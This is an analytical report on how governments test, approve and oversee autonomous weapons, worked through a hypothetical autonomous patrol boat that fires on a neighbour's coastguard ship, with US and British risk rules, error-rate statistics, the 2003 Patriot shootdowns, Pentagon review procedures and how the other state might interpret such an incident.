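The word "semi-autonomous" has a different meaning here than in the Pentagon's directive, which would class the supervised boat as autonomous.

Adding a supervisor does not reduce the checks required, which is sensible because supervisors get tired and radio links fail. A programme that skips checks in the top class must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The manager then either pays for the checks or asks for formal acceptance of a high risk.

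Code analysis is of limited use for a learned model. Engineers can read the program that runs the boat's recognition model, but the model stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights. Reading the weights is unlikely to reveal that the model treats every fast-approaching vessel as an attacker.

### Who may accept which risk

Engineers should try to reduce a risk before anybody accepts it. The best way is to choose a design without the hazard. If they can't, they can change the design to make an accident less likely or less harmful, then add protective devices, then warnings. Training and written procedures come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. A written order to keep the boat out of the strait would therefore be a weak safeguard. A would do better to add a device that locks the gun whenever the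 boat leaves the open sea.

The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), sets out who can accept the remaining risk. The programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the level of the programme executive officer, who ranks above the manager, and high risks go to the acquisition executive, the top buying official of a military department or of the whole Pentagon. A representative of the users must also agree to accept serious and high risks.

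No box in the matrix rules out fielding. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible official is willing to accept without further reduction, so even a high risk becomes acceptable once a sufficiently senior person accepts it. This usefully makes someone answerable for the decision, but it doesn't limit how much risk they can accept. The process includes a users' representative to speak for A's sailors, but no one to speak for B's.

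### Britain's rule

British practice requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Management* (2026), a code of practice for munitions, explains that a risk meets this test when the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Cost includes lost defence capability as well as money and time. A navy could therefore reject a safeguard that left its boat unable to defend itself.

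The Ministry of Defence's *Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021) sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. An unacceptable risk normally rules out the activity, even if nobody can reduce the risk further. A tolerable risk is acceptable only after the project has shown that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so the project has to keep looking for worthwhile improvements after the risk falls below the unacceptable level.

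For unusual hazards, officials often compare costs and benefits in money. The guidance suggests using about £1 million for each death prevented, though it acknowledges that the figure is contentious. If better cameras for 200 boats would prevent five deaths over the boats' lifetime, the benefit is £5 million. The buyer should clearly pay £4 million for them, and should probably pay £8 million, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. At £100 million, the buyer could probably refuse. The guidance gives no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

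The British rule is stricter about money. A project may not call a risk ALARP because its budget has run out, whereas American engineers have to reduce risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". British projects may also set stricter limits for outsiders than for trained personnel. B's coastguards would presumably count as outsiders, although the guidance gives the general public as its example. For military aviation, the British regulation *RA1210 Issue 9* adds that ministers should hear about a risk to life of potential "Societal Concern" before senior officers accept it.

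The most useful British rule for machine learning may be the munitions code's advice that assessors should assume the worst case when the available information is inadequate. Under that rule, A could not apply an error rate measured on the open sea to the strait. *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, a summary of the ministry's AI rules by the law firm Burges Salmon, similarly describes a duty to ensure that systems perform reliably within their "operational design domain", the conditions for which their designers intended them.

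The ALARP test still requires estimating the risk and judging how much is tolerable. The ministry's guidance warns that project teams that fail to meet their criteria will be tempted to change the criteria.

### Is there a public limit on unintended engagements?

The Department of Defense directive says only that unintended engagements should fall to "acceptable levels". It gives no numbers, but tasks the under secretary for research and engineering with overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons.

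The Pentagon does not appear to have published any such threshold since. Its office for developmental testing says it has no formally approved policy on testing AI yet and refers testers to guidebooks (Department of Defense, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, undated web page). The numbers in MIL-STD-882E are examples for hazards in general and do not set a limit on attacking the wrong people.

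Officials may have secret thresholds, or may set a different one for each weapon. Different thresholds would be reasonable, because a wrongful shot is more likely to kill a bystander in a crowded strait than in an empty ocean. But if A keeps its threshold secret, B cannot check whether A's boat met it.

### How many clean trials A needs

Suppose A sets its own limit of one wrongful shot in 1,000 encounters with harmless ships. It stages 60 encounters on the water, and the boat makes no mistakes. The boat's true rate of wrongful shots could still be far above the limit.

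If each encounter independently has a chance p of a wrongful shot, the chance of n encounters without one is (1 − p)^n. A boat that fires wrongly in one encounter out of 25 would pass all 60 trials in a 60-trial test about 9 percent of the time.

To find an upper bound, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

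n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. After 60 clean trials it gives an upper bound of about 5 percent, and the exact equation gives 4.9 percent. The boat's true error rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials alone can't rule out any rate below 4.9 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at ten trials a day |
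|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9 percent | 6 days |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 82 years |
| 3 million | About 1 in a million | 820 years |

With ten months of sea trials and many sailors, A could show that its boat meets the limit of 1 in 1,000, but such trials could never establish that a wrongful shot is "improbable" as MIL-STD-882E defines the term.

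These numbers also assume that the boat makes no mistakes. If it makes one, A needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show the same limit. If engineers then correct the fault, the software is a new version and, strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero.

### A small error rate in a large fleet

Suppose the boat does make only one error in 100,000 firing decisions, and A fields 200 of these boats. If each makes 50 decisions a day, the fleet makes 10,000. On average, it will fire on the wrong vessel once every ten days, or about 36 times a year.

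A would need 300,000 error-free decisions to show an error rate below 1 in 100,000. Its fleet makes that many decisions in a month, and at a rate of 1 in 100,000 it would make three errors a month on average. If A wanted no more than one wrongful shot in ten years, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 36 million, and showing that would take about 110 million error-free trials.

The errors may not be spread evenly. Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that identical weapons with the same flaw may fail at the same time. An average of one error every ten days could mean a year without errors, then dozens of wrongful shots on one foggy morning. B would find it very hard to tell those shots from a planned attack.

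Scharre also argues that the damage depends on how long a weapon keeps misbehaving before somebody can correct it. If a weapon needs approval before each engagement, its operator has a chance to notice the fault. An autonomous weapon could continue until it runs out of ammunition.

### Why the formula is optimistic

The rule of three works if the trials are independent and resemble later use, but real trials often aren't independent. Sixty approaches by the same ship on the same afternoon, in the same light, provide little more information than a few would.

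Conditions at sea also differ from those in the trials. Engineers call it distribution shift when the mix of situations a system meets in use differs from the mix in its training or test data. Suppose the boat makes one error in 100,000 decisions in clear weather but one in 100 in fog, and 1 percent of decisions happen in fog. The fleet then makes 100 decisions a day in fog and gets one of them wrong. It would fire on the wrong vessel about once a day instead of once every ten days, even though the trials measured the clear-weather error rate correctly. A could correct the estimate if it knew the error rate in fog and how often fog occurs, but it can't correct for a condition that nobody has thought of.

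The error rate is even less useful against an enemy, because the formula assumes that situations arise by chance. A hull pattern that causes the boat to make an error might appear by chance only once in a billion encounters, but an enemy can paint it on every ship.

Updates cause a different problem, because if A changes its software every month, it never has more than a month of experience with the current version. Results from earlier versions are still some evidence, but A has to argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

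Finally, even thousands of clean trials against A's own target ships are no evidence of how the boat and B's armed escort would interact.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Several of these problems occurred together during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with the American air-defence missile system Patriot. Its software classified targets and it could fire automatically, though it did not depend on machine learning. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

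A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot's software had classified the approaching aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal and received none, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired believing they were acting in self-defence. The board thought the classification rules were too broad, because they covered missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which made it harder to learn what other units were seeing.

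This could happen without the Patriot malfunctioning, because the Tornado matched its rules for a missile, much as the coastguard ship matched A's rules for an attacker. The failed transponder and the missing communications equipment removed two chances to notice the mistake.

The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and damaged it, but nobody was hurt. Both sides had American equipment and crews, so something similar could plausibly happen between rivals.

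In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. About 60 Patriot units had operated alongside some 41,000 coalition flights. The task force noted that the possible encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a very rare failure could kill. It gave no exact number, but assuming three million encounters shows how much the rating under MIL-STD-882E depends on what is counted.

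| Two fatal shootdowns, counted per | Rate | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot unit during the war | 1 in 30 | Probable | High |
| Coalition flight | About 1 in 20,000 | Remote | Serious |
| Possible encounter | 1 in 1.5 million | Improbable | Medium |

The same three deaths can therefore count as a high, serious or medium risk. No practical programme of live trials could have shown in advance that the rate per encounter was below 1 in 1.5 million, because that would take about 4.5 million encounters without an incident.

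Sixty trials can still reveal a common failure, even though they can't prove that a failure is very rare. The task force found that training exercises had repeatedly shown the identification system performing poorly. The armed forces therefore had some of the warning they needed, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

### What other evidence A could use

A could reply that nobody relies on live trials alone, and might run three million encounters in a simulator. These would give a good estimate of the boat's error rate in the simulator, but A would have to assume that the rate at sea is similar. Comparing the simulator with 60 real encounters helps to check this. By the rule of three, though, a simulator that predicted all 60 results correctly could still be wrong in almost 5 percent of encounters.

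A could also count earlier evidence. If the previous version of the boat completed 2,000 clean trials and A gives them full credit, it needs only 1,000 more to reach 3,000. The British munitions code encourages assessors to consider records from similar equipment, while MIL-STD-882E rejects historical data as a basis for software failure rates. The two positions are compatible if A uses old records for the engine and the gun mount but gives them much less weight for a recognition model it has just retrained.

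Restricting the boat's use is a stronger reply, because it reduces the number of chances to fail. Suppose A locks the guns except during a confirmed attack, so that each boat makes one firing decision a week instead of 50 a day. At the same error rate, the fleet would make one error about every nine and a half years. This assumes that the lock works, that commanders leave it on in a crisis, and that the remaining decisions are no harder than the ones removed. The last assumption is doubtful, since the boat would now make its decisions during a fight.

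Requiring an officer to approve each shot would also help. If officers caught nine out of ten errors, wrongful shots by the original fleet would fall from one every ten days to one every hundred days. An officer who sees only the boat's own display may catch far fewer, because a display that shows a coastguard ship as an attacker misleads the officer too.

Monitoring can reveal a higher error rate than A expected. Under the American standard, an official must then formally accept the revised risk. But if the boat is already armed, the first evidence of the higher rate may be a sailor's death. A safer approach is to send the fleet out with its guns locked and record when the software would have fired. In a month, 200 boats would produce 300,000 decisions in the real strait, among B's ships. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the fleet would get through such a month without a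 mistake only about one time in twenty. People would have to check the decisions accurately, however, and B might behave differently once it knew that the guns were live.

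## Who decides that a system may be fielded, and on what conditions?

Even if A's fleet gets through a month in the strait with its guns locked, somebody has to decide whether to unlock them. In the United States, accepting the safety risk may not be enough, because Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to review some autonomous weapons on top of the usual approvals.

### The American senior review

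The senior review takes place before formal development and again before fielding, and three officials must approve the weapon each time. For smaller programmes, formal development begins once engineers have reviewed the preliminary design. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

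The Department of Defense lists what they must verify. These are the main checks.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The safety and cyber protections are in place, and somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
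| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correction | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review also covers how the weapon selects targets and whether this accounts for "risks to non-targets". If a reviewer considering those risks had asked what the boat does about a fast ship that doesn't answer its radio, they might have found the bad rule at the design stage and saved B's coastguard crew.

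The tests must suit the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and the three officials who must approve the weapon decide which tests meet that standard. A working group from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff helps them. The operational test office can raise objections through this group, but the weapon does not need its approval.

The directive treats a weapon as fielded once it is available for operations, even if it is officially called a prototype. A navy, for example, could not avoid the review by calling its first twenty boats an experiment and then patrolling with them.

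### Weapons that skip the review

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed craft. It covers both semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons, but does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons or for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Two exemptions also apply to defensive weapons that have a human supervisor and target equipment rather than people. The first covers weapons that protect staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify. The exemption is understandable, because a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and armed forces have used such weapons for decades. But defensive weapons can still endanger others nearby, as they did in 2003, when Patriot shot down two allied aircraft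 and killed three airmen.

The second exemption, added in the 2023 directive, covers weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made armed ground robots easier to develop. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, this exemption isn't limited to fast or massed attacks.

A's patrol boat might well fit the exemption. If a supervisor can stop it and it fires only to protect itself, its developers could argue that it needs no senior review. The weak point in this argument is that the exemption is for "materiel targets". A coastguard ship is equipment with people inside, and the directive does not explain how to treat such a target. The exemption may have been meant for incoming drones and missiles.

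Somebody has to document the decision that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. The armed service that wants the weapon can ask the working group for advice, but the directive does not require it to. A service in a hurry therefore has some incentive to interpret the exemptions broadly.

An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and its commander needs the senior officials' approval to use it outside the exemption. If A's boat is exempt because it only defends itself, sending it to chase smugglers would require that approval.

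### When a change requires a new review

The directive requires new reviews of an approved weapon if a modified version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. These are nearly the same factors that define the conditions a system was tested under, so the rule should catch many cases in which an old test no longer applies.

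Suppose the officials approved A's boat for the open sea, and A then adds a camera, retrains the model on pictures of ferries and assigns the boat to the strait. The algorithms and the environment have both changed, so A should start again with the first review.

Smaller changes are harder to judge, because the directive does not define "substantially". If A retrains the model every month, each version may differ only slightly from the last. After two years the boat could behave very differently from the one the officials approved, even though no single update seemed to need a review. A could avoid this by comparing each new version with the approved version instead of the previous one.

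It is also unclear whether A needs a new review if it sends the boat somewhere new without modifying it. The directive's text on new reviews refers to modified versions and variants. An unmodified boat in the strait would more clearly fall under the commanders' duty to use weapons consistently with their design, testing and approval. One regional commander, who may be under pressure to have boats in the strait by Friday, could then decide whether to go beyond the tested conditions.

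### Waivers, and how often officials use the review

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit.

The waiver covers only the senior review. The directive's separate sections on testing and legal reviews still apply, so a waiver does not formally permit fielding an untested weapon. But it removes the senior officials' check that the tests took place and were good enough.

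Congress has gradually required more reporting on the directive. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe three provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy law. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers. The fiscal 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

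Basumallik and colleagues point out that, under these rules, the Pentagon doesn't have to notify the committees again if it extends a waiver beyond its expected end, and the annual reports might not mention waivers from earlier years. They suggest requiring updates on extensions and on waivers with no end date.

The public does not know how often officials have used the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a total since. Waiver notices to Congress must be unclassified, but the committees don't have to publish them. If A followed the same rules, B could read the whole procedure and still not know whether A's boat had passed the review, was exempt or had a waiver.

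### The overdue update

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. No new version appears to have been published by early December. An unpublished one may exist, but the 2023 text is the best available guide to American practice. CSIS notes that the memorandum's annual reviews put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

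The memorandum suggests what the new version might contain. The White House complains of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and wants to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also asks for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performance "under given conditions", while robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. If the Pentagon applied the definition of robustness strictly, A's developers would have to find out how the boat behaves in places where nobody plans to send it. This would be a useful addition to the 2023 checks.

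The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI by early October and calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it. Neither would automatically change the senior review.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not a human operator in the loop. A commander can meet that requirement by studying the situation and deciding to send a weapon that then chooses its own targets. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, a Pentagon official said the directive already keeps a human operator in the loop, misdescribing it as the colonel had in 2021.

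Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon assigned to update the directive in 2022, is fairly relaxed about another revision. According to NOTUS, he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Soldiers have a strong reason to reject a weapon that might explode in their hands or miss the enemy, but less reason to reject a boat that defends itself very well and occasionally mistakes a neighbour's coastguard for an attacker.

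### What the Senate committee wants to put into law

The senior review is set by a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon have a fail-safe that allows manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

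After an incident like the one in the strait, those records would give A a much better chance of learning whether its boat had mistaken the ship for an attack craft or had identified it correctly and fired anyway. The records might be less informative for a learned model, since such models are partly opaque.

The draft would also create a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth recording because they are much more common than deaths. If boats in the strait had aimed at a coastguard ship eleven times before one fired, a repository could have shown this. According to NOTUS, the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress and share details of its safety testing. Rival governments would presumably see little of this.

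The House committee's version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

As of early December, the bill does not appear to have become law, and the final text may differ from both drafts. Congress passes a defence authorization act nearly every year, so the main uncertainty is which provisions the two chambers will agree to keep.

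### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding think that delay is itself dangerous. Basumallik and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy, issued by defence secretary Pete Hegseth in January 2026, as claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying that the task force would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

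Slow testing can also be bad because conditions may change before it ends. An enemy may change its jamming every few weeks. If A spends a year testing its boat against last year's jamming, the boat could be outside its tested conditions on the day it enters service. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new AI policies may be outdated within six months, and the same may be true of test results.

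The Pentagon is reorganising around this view. In June 2026 Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). In September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to a buying system that can't keep pace with technology.

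*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo says the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not arrive.

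### The case for independent testing

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because it did not want the services to be the only judges of weapons they were eager to buy. People who have spent ten years developing an autonomous boat want it to pass its tests, and so do their commanders and contractors. An independent tester has less to lose by reporting that the boat confuses ferries with attack craft. The office's director approves operational test plans for major programmes and for any others the office chooses to oversee.

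The Senate draft would make this office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's budget by two thirds. In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered the office to reduce its staff by roughly half, to 46 people.

The planned command could weaken the office's role further. The Senate committee's draft permits a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the commander would become the main operational test authority for such systems. An officer whose job is to expand the use of drones would then also oversee the tests that could delay them. The command would know the weapons best and could test them often, which is a practical argument for this arrangement. But someone outside the command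 should be able to see the raw results and object.

Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego adds a diplomatic argument for caution in his letter to Hegseth. He worries that accidents with autonomous weapons could make the United States lose access to foreign bases and airspace. An enemy that knew this would have a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing such accidents.

A system can be fielded quickly and still be tested well if testers work alongside developers and repeat their tests after every update, as the National Academies recommended to the Air Force. This requires more testers, better test ranges and constant access to data, so the case for speed does not seem to justify cutting the test office by two-thirds.

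Other oversight is limited too. The senior officials must verify that a weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026.

### Software that only advises

The language model in A's headquarters would not need a senior review, because the directive covers only weapon systems. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a separate process for such software. A Pentagon team must write a standard framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models, including their performance, testing and security. The Pentagon must then finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028.

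According to Basumallik and colleagues, a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A model that forty staff officers use to recommend responses to a crisis would not qualify, although it could matter more than a program that helps 50,000 people write emails. A better rule would also count any model that informs decisions about force, however few people use it.

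Suppliers may also want a say in the conditions of use. In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, whose policy requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". NSPM-11 also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

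A navy has good reason not to want a supplier that can switch off its boats during a patrol. But the supplier may know better than the navy where a model is unreliable. One way to use that knowledge without giving the supplier control would be to require it to state the model's known limits in writing, and to require the officials who approve the weapon to read them.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

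Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons also requires a legal review when a military service modifies one.

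To review an ordinary gun, lawyers mostly need to know what the ammunition does and how accurately the gun fires. For A's boat, they also need to know whether it can tell a warship from a fishing boat, which it may be able to do on the open sea but not in the strait. They depend on the testers for this information. If the tests covered only the open sea, an honest legal review would have to limit its approval to the open sea.

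A legal review also sets a lower standard than a neighbour might want. A weapon can be lawful to use and still make mistakes, and lawyers do not have to find that its error rate is below any particular number. The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, so B could ask whether A's boat had been reviewed but could not insist on reading the review.

### How other countries approve military AI

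British rules cover a wider range of software than the American directive. *JSP 936*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across British defence, including decision aids. A British version of A's language model would therefore come under the same policy as a British version of its boat. The policy requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for their use of AI. Britain has also said since 2022 that it will not use weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is as flexible as the American one about appropriate levels of judgment.

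NATO leaves weapons approval to its members. Its 2021 AI strategy says that AI should have well-defined uses and that members should test it within those uses throughout its life. The Pentagon's ethical principles contain almost the same sentence. A revised strategy in 2024 called for testing arrangements across the alliance. NATO can buy quickly when it buys for itself. It said its 2025 purchase of a version of Maven took only six months from the first statement of requirements.

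China has described the weapons it considers unacceptable, but it does not appear to have published its procedure for approving the others. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations expert group, it listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than people expected of it. A weapon with all five would probably be useless to any armed force. A's boat has an off switch, so it would not meet the description, and the list would not prevent its use in the strait.

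Russia told the same group that its defence ministry had adopted a policy on AI weapons in 2022. It also argued that existing international law was sufficient. It does not appear to have published a procedure like the American senior review, though classified Russian and Chinese rules may be stricter than outsiders assume.

Ukraine has moved much of its operational testing to the battlefield. In July 2025 Brave1, a government-backed organisation for defence technology, invited foreign companies to send weapons for Ukrainian forces to try at the front. The companies would train the soldiers online and receive reports on how the weapons performed. A major advantage over a test range is that the enemy's jamming is real and up to date. Developers can also learn of a fault and send a correction in the same week.

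Some errors are hard to measure in combat, however. Soldiers notice when a drone loses its signal or misses a tank, but they may never learn that it hit a civilian van behind enemy lines, especially if the explosion destroyed the drone's camera. Ukraine also has less reason to worry about misunderstandings, since Russia already knows that Ukraine means to attack its forces. A and B are at peace, so a single wrong shot could do far more political damage, and a risk that is reasonable for a country fighting off an invasion would be reckless for A.

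### International commitments

The most specific international promises about testing are in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. More than fifty countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. The declaration says states should test military AI rigorously within its well-defined uses and throughout its life, and should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. It also says they should check that updates to systems that keep learning have not weakened critical safety features, and that senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences.

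These commitments closely resemble the American directive, and a country that kept them would probably have fewer accidents. But the declaration is not legally binding, contains no numbers and does not require states to share their test results. A could endorse it, test its boat only on the open sea and then send it to the strait. This would break the spirit of the declaration, yet B would have no procedure for finding out.

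Each government still decides for itself how much testing is enough and how much of it to disclose. A treaty could have changed that, but according to Løvold, Russia and the United States blocked legal rules at the November 2026 review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

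## Why can an adversary mistake a malfunction for a decision, or a decision for a malfunction?

A does not have to disclose how it tested its boat, so B must judge the shooting in the strait mostly from what its own people saw and recorded. Suppose the boat fired three bursts at the coastguard ship without warning, killed two sailors and then stopped, and an hour later A's government called the shooting an accident. Each of these facts fits all four explanations.

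| What B observes | Ordered or designed | Malfunction | Out-of-conditions use | Third-party interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boat gave no radio warning | A wanted surprise | The fault skipped the warning | The model took the ship for an attacker, and A's rules require no warning to attackers | False signals showed the boat an attack |
| It stopped after three bursts | A wanted to frighten B, not sink the ship | A backup system took over | The ship turned, and the model no longer classed it as a threat | The intruder lost the connection |
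| A's other boats stayed on patrol | A is ready to fire again | A has not found the fault | A still thinks the strait is safe enough | A has not noticed the intrusion |
| A called it an accident | A prepared the excuse in advance | A is telling the truth | A is leaving out the missing tests | A has guessed wrong |

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception* that people take evidence that fits their theory as proof of it and overlook that it fits other theories too. In 1940 Britain and Norway detected German warships heading north and expected them to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' early course fitted that theory, but it also fitted the invasion of Norway that followed.

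B therefore needs evidence that is hard to reconcile with at least one explanation. For example, if A's marines landed on a disputed islet while B was still rescuing its crew, a malfunction would be a poor explanation. Identical boats with the same flaw can fail together, so several firing at the same moment could still be a malfunction, even if it looked just as damning.

### What B loses when there is no crew

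If a crewed patrol ship had fired, B might have overheard its captain talking to headquarters, or an officer shouting at the gunner to stop. Sailors also gossip in port, and some eventually defect or write memoirs. The crew can lie, and A might not let B question them, but B could at least ask others about them.

An autonomous boat may send no radio traffic. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that autonomous and remotely controlled weapons may look identical from the outside, because the difference can be as small as a checkbox on an operator's screen. They argue that no state would let others inspect its weapons software, and that a state that did could change it back within minutes of the inspection.

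The boat's logs might settle the question if they survive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines an American drone that attacks a Chinese air-defence system because it classifies the radar as hostile. The clash destroys both machines and their logs, and each government accuses the other of starting the fight.

Even an honest A might refuse to hand over its logs, because they could show B how far the boat can see, what confuses it and how to jam it. B therefore can't infer guilt from A's refusal.

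The presence of a crew also helps B interpret a shot. An officer who orders a crewed ship to fire exposes the crew to return fire, so B can assume that somebody took the decision seriously. With an uncrewed boat, A risks only money, which makes a deliberate shot more plausible. An accidental shot is also more plausible, because no gunner was there to hesitate.

### Why "it was an accident" proves so little

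Jervis later distinguished signals from indices, as his Columbia colleague Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000). A signal is something a government can easily send whether or not it is true, such as a diplomatic note. An index is behaviour that is very hard to fake or closely tied to what the government is really like. A's statement about an accident is a signal. If A had moved ammunition and hospital ships towards the strait a week earlier, B would have an index of a planned attack, though a clever government may learn to manipulate indices too.

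James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), shows why statements can carry no information when a state loses nothing by making them. In his model, one state announces what it would fight for, and then another decides how much of something in dispute to seize. If tough words would make the second state take less, the first would use them whether or not it was willing to fight. The second state can work this out, so it ignores the announcement and takes as much as it would have taken anyway.

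The same reasoning applies to A's excuse. An honest government suffers because a dishonest one would say the same thing. Fearon describes a similar case from July 1914, when Russian officials warned that their country would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate.

A signal is informative only if sending it would harm a government with something to hide more than one with nothing to hide. Suppose A could withdraw all its armed boats from the strait for a year. The invented numbers below show how much each choice might harm A, assuming that B retaliates if A says nothing and otherwise accepts A's explanation.

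| A's choice | Cost to A if the boat malfunctioned | Cost to A if A ordered the shots |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Say it was an accident | 1 | 1 |
| Say so and withdraw the boats | 3 | 12 |

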